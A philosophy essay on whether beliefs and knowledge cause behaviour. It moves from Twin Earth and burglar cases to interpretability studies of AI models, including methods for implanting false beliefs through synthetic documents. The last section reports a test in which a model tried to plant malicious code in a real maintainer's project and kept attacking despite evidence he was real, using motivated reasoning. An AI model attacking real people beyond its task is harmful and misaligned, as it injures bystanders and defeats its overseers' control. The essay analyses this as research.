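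Neither factor screens off the other here, because Lilian needs both to succeed. Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, remarks that philosophers have traditionally used beliefs to explain only what people attempt. Lilian's brain state is enough to explain why she tries to drink water, but not why she succeeds.

Lilian drinks water only in the top row, which is also the only row in which she could know that there is water in the glass. This appears to support Maze and Michell, but the top row also differs from the one below it in having water in the glass. Nobody can drink water from a glass of gin, whatever she knows, so the presence of water, rather than Lilian's knowledge of it, seems to explain the difference in what she drinks.

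To test whether the knowledge makes a difference of its own, we would have to remove it while keeping the brain state and the water. Suppose that while Lilian is out of the room, her flatmate swaps the water for gin, then replaces the gin with fresh water. Lilian comes back and believes there is water in the glass because she poured some earlier. Her belief is true, but most philosophers would say that she doesn't know, because she is right only by luck. She still reaches for the glass and drinks water. The brain state and the water together therefore screen off the knowledge. Maze and Michell could say that she does know, despite the luck, but then it is hard to see what her knowing consists of besides the brain state and the water.

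### The burglar who searched all night

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that knowledge makes more difference to longer actions than to brief ones, such as reaching for a glass, which takes about a second. He holds that knowing is a state of mind in its own right, rather than a belief with something added, and that a person can know something only if it is true.

Logins, in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* (2021), quotes Williamson's main example. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although he is more likely to be caught the longer he stays. Williamson thinks we explain this well by saying that when the burglar went in, he knew there was a diamond in the house, and less well by saying only that he believed this and was right. Someone might have told him that there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. His belief that there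 was a diamond in the house would then be true, but he would probably give it up after looking under the bed, and go home.

In an invented example, 100 burglars each enter a house, correctly believing that there is a diamond inside. Sixty of them know there is a diamond, and 54 of these search all night. The other 40 believe this without knowing it, and 12 of these search all night.

- P(persists | knows) = 54/60 = 0.9
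- P(persists | believes truly) = 66/100 = 0.66
- P(persists | believes truly without knowing) = 12/40 = 0.3

If real burglars were like these, we could predict a burglar's behaviour better from whether he knew the diamond was there than from whether he had a true belief that it was.

Internalists can reply that these burglars had different inner states before they entered the house. The man with the tip about the bed has a different brain from a man who looked through the window and saw the owner wearing the diamond. If all 60 who know are like the man at the window and the other 40 all had the tip, we could sort them by their inner states and get the same 0.9 and 0.3 without mentioning knowledge.

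A fairer test would compare burglars who are the same inside. Logins discusses two such cases by Bernard Molyneux. In one, somebody removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. The burglar can't know it is in the house, because it isn't, but he searches all night anyway. In the other, an exact physical duplicate takes the burglar's place on the way there. Molyneux thinks the duplicate knows nothing about that house, because he has had no dealings with it, but the duplicate ransacks it just as thoroughly.

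Williamson answers that the inner state in these cases is too specific to be a good explanation. People can come to know about a diamond in countless ways, and a full description of one burglar's brain would include cells that control the flicker of his eyes. He would have searched just as long if those cells had been different. Drayson, in *Extended minds and prime mental conditions*, illustrates the point with a man who has food poisoning. "His chicken was undercooked" is a better explanation than one that adds that the chicken came with beets, bacon and navy beans, and also better than "it was something he ate", which is too vague.

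This answer works against internalists who offer a complete description of the brain, but internalists can offer a simpler description. The burglars who persist are mostly those who are confident that there is a diamond and whose confidence doesn't depend on its being in a particular place. That description leaves out the eye movements and covers the man who arrives after the diamond has gone. Logins says that to replace knowledge, an internalist must find an inner state that people have when they persist and lack when they give up. This kind of confidence comes fairly close, although a burglar whose many reasons are all false could start with it and still give up when he discovers during the night that they are false.

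"He knew there was a diamond in the house" may itself be too vague. Drayson reports the philosopher Stephen Yablo's suggestion that explanations by knowledge could be too general to explain much. A burglar who knows that the diamond is in the top drawer also knows that it is in the house, but he will leave within five minutes instead of searching the whole house.

### Beliefs that survive the night

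In another of Williamson's examples, somebody is about to knock on your door and you are tempted not to answer. You want to know whether he will take offence. Williamson thinks you would ask whether the visitor knows you are in, not whether he believes it.

Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, explain why the visitor's knowledge might matter. When nobody answers, he becomes less sure that you are in, and his confidence should fall equally whether he knew you were in or only believed it. But he may then think about why he believed it. If he had reasoned badly, he may notice the mistake, change his mind and leave without a grudge, whereas if he knew, he has no such mistake to find. On this account, knowledge matters only because it makes a belief more likely to last.

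Magnus and Cohen conclude that the visitor's having a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains why he takes offence just as well as his knowledge does. They add that knowledge doesn't always last either, since he could forget what he knew or wrongly talk himself out of it. One might object that it is cheating to explain what someone does by whether his belief will survive. They answer that the belief either survives or doesn't before he takes offence, and that whatever will make it last is already there when he knocks.

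Logins thinks this substitute faces a dilemma. If a belief that survives scrutiny is just a stubborn one, it won't cover the many people who persist because they know something but aren't stubborn. If it is one that is secure whatever the person goes on to find out, it sounds the same as knowledge. But a belief can also last because the believer has no chance to check it. Suppose someone wrongly tells a burglar that the diamond is in the safe, which takes until dawn to open. The diamond is in a drawer in the same house, so his belief that it is in the house is true, but it isn't knowledge. He works on the safe all night, though he isn't stubborn.

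Logins also discusses a related proposal by Jens Kipper, who points out that searching all night correlates more closely with believing all night that there is a diamond than with having known it at the start. Logins replies that this doesn't make the continuing belief a cause of the search. Someone may digest his lunch all afternoon while walking around his office, but the digestion doesn't make him walk.

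The warning about correlations is a good one, but we can distinguish the two cases by intervening. If we could stop the man's digestion without hurting him, he would keep walking, whereas the burglar would leave if we convinced him at one in the morning that the diamond was at the bank. His belief at one o'clock is therefore a cause of his searching at two. Given what he believes at one and what he finds after that, whether he knew about the diamond when he came in makes little difference to his searching at two.

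The surroundings do matter, because what the burglar finds in the house affects whether he goes on believing there is a diamond in it. Two burglars who are identical at midnight may believe different things half an hour later if one of them opens a letter from the bank. But the house affects them through what they see and touch. If both found exactly the same things all night, they would search for the same length of time, even if only one house had a hidden diamond.

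Logins also argues that even if we don't need knowledge to explain actions, we need it to explain some emotions. Regret is a plausible example, because Williamson counts it among the attitudes that people can have only to what is true. A woman can regret leaving the gas on only if she did leave it on. But if she wrongly thinks she did, she will feel just as bad and hurry home just as fast. We may decline to call her feeling regret, but this seems to be a fact about how we use the word.

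### Causes in proportion to their effects

The complaint that some explanations are too specific also appears in a more general theory of causes. Yablo (2000), in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, argues that neither brain states nor narrow content prevents wide mental states from being causes, and that a wide state may be more proportional to its effect than either of these. He illustrates proportionality in earlier work with a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would also have pecked at a crimson one, so it is better to say that the pigeon pecked because the triangle was red than because it was scarlet.

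Macdonald and Macdonald argued that Lilian could have reached for water even if her brain had been in a slightly different state. Its exact state is therefore, like scarlet, more specific than the effect required, and her belief seems more proportional to her reaching.

It is less clear that this favours wide content. If we are explaining why an arm goes out, a belief about water seems too specific, as scarlet was, and the counterpart of red is something Lilian shares with her twin.

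Yablo's idea is more promising if the effect itself extends into the world. Over the years, Lilian gets water from taps, bottles and mountain streams. The state she shares with her twin isn't enough to produce this effect, since it leads the twin to a different liquid, whereas Lilian's beliefs about water fit the effect rather well. But, as in the table's case of drinking water, Lilian gets water rather than twin-water because water comes out of the taps on Earth, so a critic can again attribute the difference to the water.

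One can also doubt that causation depends much on proportionality. The triangle's being scarlet surely helped to make the pigeon peck, since the triangle was red by being scarlet. Perhaps Yablo has described which causes are worth mentioning rather than which things are causes.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit drew a distinction in 1990 that applies to this doubt. When water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, some molecule has struck the glass hard enough to break it. The water's temperature doesn't give the glass an extra push, but it ensures that some molecule will strike hard enough. If the one that broke the glass had missed, another would have broken it. Jackson and Pettit called an explanation by temperature a program explanation, because a computer program also ensures that certain things happen while the circuits make them happen.

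They thought that wide content could explain behaviour in this way. Given that Lilian is thirsty, her belief that there is water in the glass ensures that her brain will be in one of the many states that would move her arm. The particular state it is in moves her arm. In *Primeness, Internalism, Explanation*, Jackson also defends a distinctive role for knowledge in causal explanations of behaviour, although he disagrees with Williamson about what knowledge is. He thinks it combines an inner condition and an outer one. People in deep comas know nothing because they fail to meet the inner condition. Nobody meets the outer condition for knowing that all swans are white, because some swans are black.

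On Jackson and Pettit's account, content is informative but doesn't cause anything. Similarly, a coin's being a quarter more or less ensures that it has the size and weight that operate Dretske's vending machine. The account therefore doesn't resolve the worry that content is like the value of a coin.

### Whether content matters to a computation

Fodor's theory that thinking is computation makes the worry worse, because computers seem to respond only to the form of their symbols. Rescorla (2012), in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, rejects this picture of computers and argues that content can matter to a computation. His argument uses interventionism, the theory that we explain something causally by saying how it would have differed if an intervention had changed other factors.

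A pocket calculator shows why this approach is attractive. If we use it to halve 12, it displays 6, and if we change the number to 14, it displays 7. Changing the number to be halved changes the answer, and we can predict the new answer without knowing anything about the machine's circuits.

In *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, Rescorla (2018) applies the same theory to psychology, especially the study of perception. Many psychologists think that the visual system combines what reaches the eyes with assumptions about the world, such as that light usually comes from above. This is why a shaded disc can look like a bump one way up and a dent the other way up. In 2004, Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst changed this assumption by letting people feel shapes that fitted light coming from a somewhat different direction. Afterwards, the same shading looked different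 to them. It is natural to say that changing what these people's visual systems took to be true about light changed what they saw.

A follower of Fodor will point out that the training must also have changed the form of something in their brains. Similarly, typing 14 instead of 12 changes the voltages in the calculator, and the voltages determine what it displays. Rescorla's examples show that we can change behaviour by changing content, but not that we can do so without also changing form.

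*From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental* grants that computations are insensitive to content but denies that this makes content irrelevant. It argues from the fact that one physical state can carry out more than one computation. For example, suppose an electronic gate gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes "and". If high voltage means "false", the same gate computes "or", because its output is "true" whenever at least one input is. So the voltages alone don't determine which computation the gate performs, and content might. This may be right about how we should describe the gate, but relabelling the voltages wouldn't change any of them.

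Frances Egan holds something close to the view that content is only a label. She thinks the mathematical function a brain structure computes is enough to explain what the structure does, and that talk of content merely helps us see how the theory bears on what we wanted to know. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues, against Egan, that content is a genuine part of the explanation in some areas of neuroscience. Even if it is, it might explain in the way that Jackson and Pettit describe.

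### Changing the content without changing the brain

The difficulty with all these tests is that we may be unable to change the content of a belief without also changing the brain. If Lilian's flatmate tells her that the glass holds bleach, she won't reach for it. But her flatmate's words change both what she believes and the state of her brain, so we can't tell from this which change stopped her from reaching.

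This alone shouldn't count against content. Nobody can cool a flask of water while every molecule in it keeps moving exactly as before, yet we don't conclude that temperature has no effects. If one thing can't vary without another, it is unreasonable to require that we vary the first while holding the second fixed. Philosophers disagree about whether interventionists can apply this reasoning to the mind. *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling* argues that they can, although their causal models then have to be somewhat unorthodox.

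The comparison with temperature supports a causal role for narrow content more than for wide content. Two flasks whose molecules move in the same way must have the same temperature, but two people who are internally identical can differ in wide content. We can therefore imagine that Lilian had the same brain but grew up on Twin Earth, so that her belief was about something else, and she would still reach in the same way.

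No one could carry out this experiment. By the time a move to Twin Earth had changed what Lilian's thoughts were about, her brain would have changed in countless other ways. Psychologists can rarely alter even one chosen state of a living brain, although *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) points out that researchers can experiment far more freely on artificial systems. But the difficulty doesn't matter much, because most philosophers on both sides already agree about what would happen to Lilian.

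Which beliefs we compare matters more. Psychologists can usually cite wide content safely, because they want to know what Lilian would have done if she had believed that the glass held bleach, not what she would have done if she had believed that it held twin-water. But a philosopher who wants to know whether the wideness of the content helps to cause behaviour has to compare Lilian with her twin.

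One might say instead that the belief and the brain state are each enough to make Lilian reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eugene Mills defends a view like this about mental and physical causes in general. The view requires that the brain state would have produced the movement without the belief, and that the belief would have produced it without the brain state. The first requirement seems to hold, since Lilian's twin has the brain state and reaches without believing anything about water. For the second, if Lilian had held her belief with a slightly different brain state, she would still have reached, but that other brain state would have moved her arm, so we still haven't found a case in which the belief does so by itself.

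Williamson denies that a belief divides into an inner part and an outer part that can vary independently. Magnus and Cohen retell his example. A traveller has met tigers in the mountains and schmigers, which look just like tigers, in the jungle. She has forgotten the jungle and believes that tigers growl. A second traveller has met tigers in the jungle and schmigers in the mountains. He has forgotten the mountains and also believes that tigers growl. A third traveller has the first traveller's inner state and the second's surroundings. She remembers only the animals in the mountains, which were schmigers, so she believes that schmigers growl. She has no belief about tigers, even though she shares her inner state with one person who does and her surroundings with another.

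The example shows that we can't work out what someone believes by considering her brain and her surroundings separately. We also need to know which animals her memories came from. Magnus and Cohen accept this, but point out that an internalist can too, because the memory is still an inner state and its origin is still a fact about the past. Maze and Michell would welcome the point that the connection between the memory and its origin matters to what the traveller believes. They would still have to show that it matters to what she does, since she will run from a tiger whether her memories are of tigers or schmigers.

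### Trusting the explanations people already give

The principle that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause seems to leave beliefs no part in causing behaviour. Baker thinks philosophers are wrong to start from this principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she replies that if it threatens the explanations that people and scientists rely on, we should give up the principle. We have far better evidence that people act on their beliefs than for any general theory of causes.

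She also denies that the mechanism behind a process determines what the process is. A cash machine pays her from her bank account. The same mechanism could instead hand out green slips whose numbers indicated which employees she should lay off. If we knew only the machine's internal mechanism, we wouldn't know which it was doing. Similarly, a neuroscientist who knew everything about Lilian's brain might not know that she was asking for water.

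Baker is right that a philosophical principle shouldn't make us stop explaining actions by beliefs. It is harder to say what the success of these explanations proves, because something can be a good predictor without being a cause. Sailors used barometers to predict the weather for centuries, though the needle had no effect on it. But people can also change what someone does by changing what that person believes. Teachers, advertisers and liars do this every day without knowing anything about nerves. Lilian's flatmate can keep her away from the gin by telling her that it is bleach, and the same lie would work equally well on Twin Earth.

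## Whether AI systems have beliefs that cause what they do

Programmers can run two identical copies of an AI system in different surroundings, or stop one halfway through a calculation, change some of its numbers and let it finish. Nobody can make an exact copy of Lilian, or change one state of her brain while leaving the rest alone. If AI systems have beliefs, they are therefore the best subjects for testing whether the content of a belief affects what the believer does. Maze and Michell would have denied that AI systems have beliefs.

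### Michell's argument about computers

Cognitive scientists have often treated the computer as proof that inner representation is possible. As Mackay and Petocz describe the reasoning, computers process information by applying rules to symbols that represent things outside them, so minds could in principle do the same.

Maze thought that computers don't really know anything. Michell argued that even if a computer's states represent things, what they represent depends on how a programmer or user interprets them. Suppose that a shop uses a program to count bottles of gin, and a school uses the same program to count pupils. The number 40 in the memory stands for bottles in the shop and pupils in the school, and nothing in the machine marks the difference. But the representations that are supposed to explain Lilian's behaviour must stand for a particular thing without anyone interpreting them.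 Michell concluded that computers may be useful models of the brain processes that make knowing possible, but that they don't prove that such representations exist.

Mackay and Petocz add that computers prove that no inner state could have a meaning of its own. But even if a computer's states have only the meanings people give them, it doesn't follow that no other inner state could have its own. Michell needed Anderson's thesis about relations to reach that conclusion.

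His argument suits a program whose author decided what each number would stand for. Nobody made such decisions for most current AI systems. A language model is a neural network, a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that it turns a passage of text into long lists of other numbers, passes these through a series of layers, and ends with a probability for each word that might come next. The numbers in the layers are called activations. During training, the program compares each prediction with the word that came next and slightly adjusts the weights to make that word more probable. Engineers choose this procedure but not what any activation will correspond to, so researchers have to investigate to find out.

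Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a pattern that researchers found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it activated the pattern, though other bridges sometimes did too. When the researchers amplified the pattern, the model wrote obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge.

Michell could answer that the pattern is a sign of the bridge only for the researchers, who are now its interpreters. But the pattern was affecting what the model wrote before anyone had found it. It resembles the metal strip in a thermostat, except that no one put it there for a purpose. Training produced it because it helped the model predict text.

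According to Mackay and Petocz, McMullen also applied his argument about concepts to neural networks, arguing that they would need a concept such as sameness before they could acquire any meanings. Yet a network that starts with random weights can come to treat "sofa" and "couch" alike without first detecting that they have anything in common. McMullen could still deny that treating two words alike amounts to having a concept. In a trained network, an inner state can come to depend on something and guide behaviour without anyone having assigned it a meaning, but this doesn't prove that the state is about that thing.

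### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Content externalists can look for the missing connection in the model's history. Putnam could talk about elms although he couldn't tell them from beeches, because other speakers could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* A model trained only on text has never encountered an elm, but the text has a history that leads back through its writers to real trees. They argued that this history may be enough for the model's word "elm" to refer to elms.

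One difficulty is that Putnam intended to use "elm" as other people did, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. A parrot might pick up the word from a botanist, giving its squawk a similar history, but few people would say it was talking about trees. A model can use "elm" appropriately in many new sentences, which no parrot can do, but that difference lies in how the model uses the word rather than where it got it.

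In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that externalists based their theories too closely on human beings. If we remove what is peculiar to humans from those theories, they think, a program's output can be about something because of the program's history and function. For example, the number a loan-scoring program gives an applicant might mean that the applicant is a bad risk, even if nothing in the program resembles a banker's thoughts.

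In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière asked whether a language model's activations, as well as its words, can be about the world. They used a theory close to Dretske's and Millikan's, on which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so. Predicting text rewards a model for matching other text, so it is not obvious that this selects for states that carry information about the world. But developers usually train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, and people often care whether an answer is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière thought this further training can make a model's states represent the world, and that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

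Suppose that these externalists are right, and that by 1750 the people of Twin Earth had written the same books as people here, letter for letter. Engineers on each planet train a network on those books, with the same starting weights and the texts in the same order. The trained networks will be identical and will give the same answers to the same questions, although one network's word "water" refers to H2O and the other's to XYZ. So if a model's history makes its states about water, we still need to explain how their being about water could affect what the model writes.

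### What Maze and Michell would require

According to relational externalism, a model could have a belief only if it were related to a situation in the way a knower is. The model would need properties of its own, which it clearly has, because it runs on chips with electrical properties. The situations it could know about are harder to identify.

A model might use pictures from a camera to control a robot arm, so that the arm follows a glass when somebody slides it along the table and lifts off a saucer when somebody covers the glass with one. If, as Michell held, we can see in such movements what Lilian believes, an onlooker would have similar grounds for saying that this system knows where the glass is. The same could apply to a model that has no camera but can run commands on a computer. If it lists the files in a folder, finds one missing and restores it, its actions fit the state of the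 folder much as Lilian's fit the position of her glass.

For a model that has only ever received text, however, every word is like "vesi" to a tourist who knows neither Finnish nor what water is. A strict follower of Michell should conclude that such a model may know situations involving words, such as "thirst" often following "quench", but nothing about water. Chalmers thinks it is hard to say whether such a model's beliefs would be mainly about words or also about the world, but he argues that the model can at least represent how the world is structured.

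People also learn a great deal from text. The man who gets up for the seven o'clock train may know about it only from a timetable. Michell could point out that the man has dealt with trains and clocks. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't clearly settle the case of a model that learned nearly everything from text and now also uses cameras or tools.

Maze would also have said that only drives know anything, so a system without drives has no beliefs, even if it has a good camera. Whether a model has anything like a drive is part of the question of whether it has goals. But there is much less reason to require drives for belief if the whole person knows things, rather than each drive.

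### Beliefs as an interpreter's tool

Daniel Dennett proposed a much easier test for whether a system has beliefs. Someone playing chess against a computer will predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threats on the board than by studying its circuits. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He held that if we can reliably predict what a system does by treating it as having beliefs and desires, it has them, and there is no deeper fact to discover.

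By this test, many current AI systems have beliefs. If a model has read a file that contains a mistake, a programmer will often predict what it does next by assuming that it knows about the mistake. But the test makes it harder to see how a belief could be a cause. If "it believes its queen is in danger" only summarises how a chess program tends to move, the belief can't also cause it to move that way. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful for predicting when things will tip over but aren't physical parts of those things.

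Chalmers also wants to interpret AI systems in terms of their beliefs and goals, but he would use evidence from inside them. He contrasts Davidson, who interpreted people from their behaviour, with the philosopher David Lewis, who asked how we could work out what a man named Karl believes from all the physical facts about him. For an AI system, Chalmers proposes starting from its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its surroundings. The aim would be to produce a running log of the system's judgements and goals. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

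Chalmers argues that we need to know more than which concepts are active in a model. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know whether the model wants what it represents, believes it or is merely supposing it.

To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he suggests looking for "generalized" beliefs and desires, which don't require a mind. He allows that even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This approach is sensible for engineers, but we learn little about whether a model resembles Lilian by finding such a belief in it.

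Chalmers recognises that externalism makes his project harder, since an interpreter would need to know about a system's surroundings as well as its computations. The interpreter could include those surroundings where they are known, or use only narrow content. He thinks we could also replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here", usually without losing much explanatory power. He is surely right when the aim is to predict what a model will write, because the networks on Earth and Twin Earth write the same things.

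He also concedes that an account of the computation may predict behaviour better than an account of beliefs. He values the account of beliefs because people can understand it, and it gives reasons and captures patterns that the computational details would hide. Jackson and Pettit could say all of that about an explanation that cites the contents of beliefs, even if those contents cause nothing.

### Standards for an inner belief

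Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs that help to produce behaviour. Some critics say that a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving offspring, and people came to keep track of truths in the process. A model might likewise keep track of which sentences are true because this helps it to predict text.

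They propose four requirements for an inner state to count as belief-like. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** where we would expect the model to know the answer, the state should usually mark true sentences as true.
- **Coherence:** if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
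- **Uniformity:** we should be able to read the state in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or people.
- **Use:** the model should use the state in working out what to write.

To find such a state, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that uses a model's activations to predict whether a sentence is true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that seemed to do this well. But Herrmann and Levinstein report that on a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the set included sentences with "not" in them. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth.

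Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in a system's internal state, as a tree's age is present in its rings. The information affects behaviour only if the system uses it, and the best way to test this is to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Changing a state and watching the output

The usual method has four steps.

1. Run the model on some input and record its activations.
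2. Find a pattern of activations that seems to correspond to something, often with a probe.
3. Run the model again on the same input, but replace that pattern with one that corresponds to something else.
4. Compare the two outputs.

A well-known early example used Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. In a 2023 paper, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves, mostly from about 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. The network received only the names of squares, such as e4, and no description of the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

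The researchers then trained probes on the network's activations. Chalmers reports that a probe could detect whether there was a black disc on e4, and that when the researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white disc, the network produced moves that suited a white disc. Li and colleagues found that this worked even when no legal game could reach the altered board.

This is a hard case for relational externalists. There was no white disc on e4 for the network to be related to, and when the board is impossible, no real game could have produced that position. Ignorance of the black disc doesn't explain the network's choices either, because it wouldn't lead the network to choose moves that suit a white one. Representationalists can simply say that an inner state misrepresented the board and guided the output.

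However, the experiment doesn't show that the state had its effects because it was about a disc. The program that generated the games needed no physical board. If gardeners planted red and white tulips in a grid according to the same rules, a network trained on lists of their plantings would be identical, and the same changes to its activations would have the same results. Michell's point about the bottles and the pupils therefore still holds, even though nobody assigned a meaning to the network's states.

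Being able to change a network's behaviour doesn't settle exactly what its internal state represents. The researchers labelled discs as black or white, which was good enough for changing the network's moves but wasn't the best description of the state. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler kind of probe worked well if it distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's.

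Researchers have used similar methods on facts about the world. Chalmers describes experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on a model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. After they adjusted the weights in that region to produce "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when other researchers gave an edited model the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't supply "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would probably have completed the sentence that way, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

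### How deeply models believe implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests to distinguish a belief from a superficial change of this kind. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact in a model. In the first, they wrote 20 persuasive prompts and used the most effective one. In the second, they edited the model's weights directly. In the third, they trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

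Direct editing did badly on most tests. Prompting and training on documents both led the model to use the false fact in new tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get.

The researchers challenged both models, either by telling them to answer according to what they actually believed or by having another model argue against them for four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the false fact, whereas the model trained on documents usually kept it and often tried to persuade its opponent. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, more reasoning made almost no difference.

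Facts that contradicted basic science were less secure. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, a model used that law to solve physics problems, but it could also identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text. If a person did this, we would wonder what she believed, and we might conclude that she had only learned to use the law for certain exercises.

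Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, using probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. The probes usually classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. They did the same when the model was only prompted with the false claims, except for the most blatant ones, even though the prompted model was the one that abandoned the claims under pressure. So a probe classifying a statement as true is weak evidence that the model has a settled belief in it.

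In a stricter test, they implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell true statements from false ones, including the implanted ones. The probes still detected most of the false facts but failed on the most plausible ones, which were about recent events. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of this.

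Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe false facts without training a new model for each one. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a marked position before its document. They then put new false facts in the same position, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. If the training worked, the model would plan a visitor's trip to the Canadian capital as a trip to New York City in the Himalayas.

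An answer counted as a success only if it treated the fact as true and didn't cite the prompt as the source. On simple questions about facts not in the training documents, the success rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Part of that increase occurred because the model became less likely to say where it got the fact. In a smaller experiment, the original model went along with 30 per cent of the new facts but cited the prompt in most of those answers, so its success rate was 8 per cent. After training on 40 facts with 500 documents each, it went along with 57 per cent and cited the prompt in a smaller share of those answers, so its success rate rose to 32 per cent.

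Sutradhar and Roger say that behaviour alone can't prove that a model believes a fact, and that by "believes" they mean only that it behaves as if it did. They therefore used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they would tend to produce. When the original model's prompt contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in this translation well above their usual rate. In the trained model, these words appeared no more often for a false fact than for a true one.

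This makes it less likely that the trained model was marking the fact as false while pretending to accept it. It doesn't show that the model believed the fact, since someone can suppose something for the sake of argument without continuing to think it's false. Slocum and colleagues found some signs that models represent implanted facts somewhat like hypothetical ones. Sutradhar and Roger's model was also easier to talk out of a false fact than a model trained on documents about that fact alone.

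### Whether the content or only the state is a cause

If researchers train one model on documents that give 350 degrees as the baking temperature for cakes and another on documents that give 450, the two models will write different recipes. A natural explanation is that the models believe different things about cakes, but the documents also give them different weights, just as the flatmate's lie about bleach changes Lilian's brain. To separate wide content from the inner state, we need two models like Lilian and her twin, with the same inner state but beliefs that differ in wide content.

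An engineer could connect one copy of a model to a real oven and another to a simulated oven that sends back the same readings. If both copies also use the same random numbers, they will send the same commands, apart from hardware faults and small rounding differences. We know this without running the experiment because engineers design computers to work that way. So if one copy's states are about a real oven and the other's are not, that difference has no effect on the commands.

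The experiments on Othello and on implanted facts therefore support the claim that inner states cause what models do. They also show that describing those states by their content is useful, since the researchers used such descriptions to decide what to change and what to expect. They don't show that content has an effect beyond that of the activations.

Dretske's theory gives content a larger role in explaining behaviour, and at first it seems to suit trained networks better than people. The state that corresponds to a disc on e4 came to control the Othello network's predictions because it correlated with the disc's presence there in the training games. That past correlation helps explain the state's present effects. But this explanation doesn't extend to the cakes. No state of the model ever indicated that bakers use 450 degrees, because they don't. The model learned to write such recipes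 from entirely false documents, so it was shaped by the text rather than by any fact about baking.

### A model told that its target was real

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into the project of a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Its researchers were not yet sure "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

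In October the Institute reported a replay of the case by its researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, to which they had added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the model was on the real internet. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its actions. The additions did not lower the rate of attack, and even with all 16 the model continued the attack in every sample. But when the researchers asked it directly, the model needed about four additions on average to answer, more often than not, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the test.

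The model may have believed the maintainer was real and attacked anyway. It may instead have believed throughout that he was simulated, and answered the questions by repeating what was in the summary. Or it may have had no single belief on the matter, with one set of inner states producing its answers and another guiding the attack.

When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. So the model wasn't simply ignoring the summary, even though the information that the maintainer was real didn't change what it did.

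While attacking, the model often wrote that its targets were simulated, but gave poor reasons. For instance, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI too because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern motivated reasoning. Michell similarly suggests that a person in error may have a motive for not knowing something. But in many attacks, the model's written reasoning never considered whether real people might be harmed, so it isn't clear that a belief that the targets were simulated guided those attacks.

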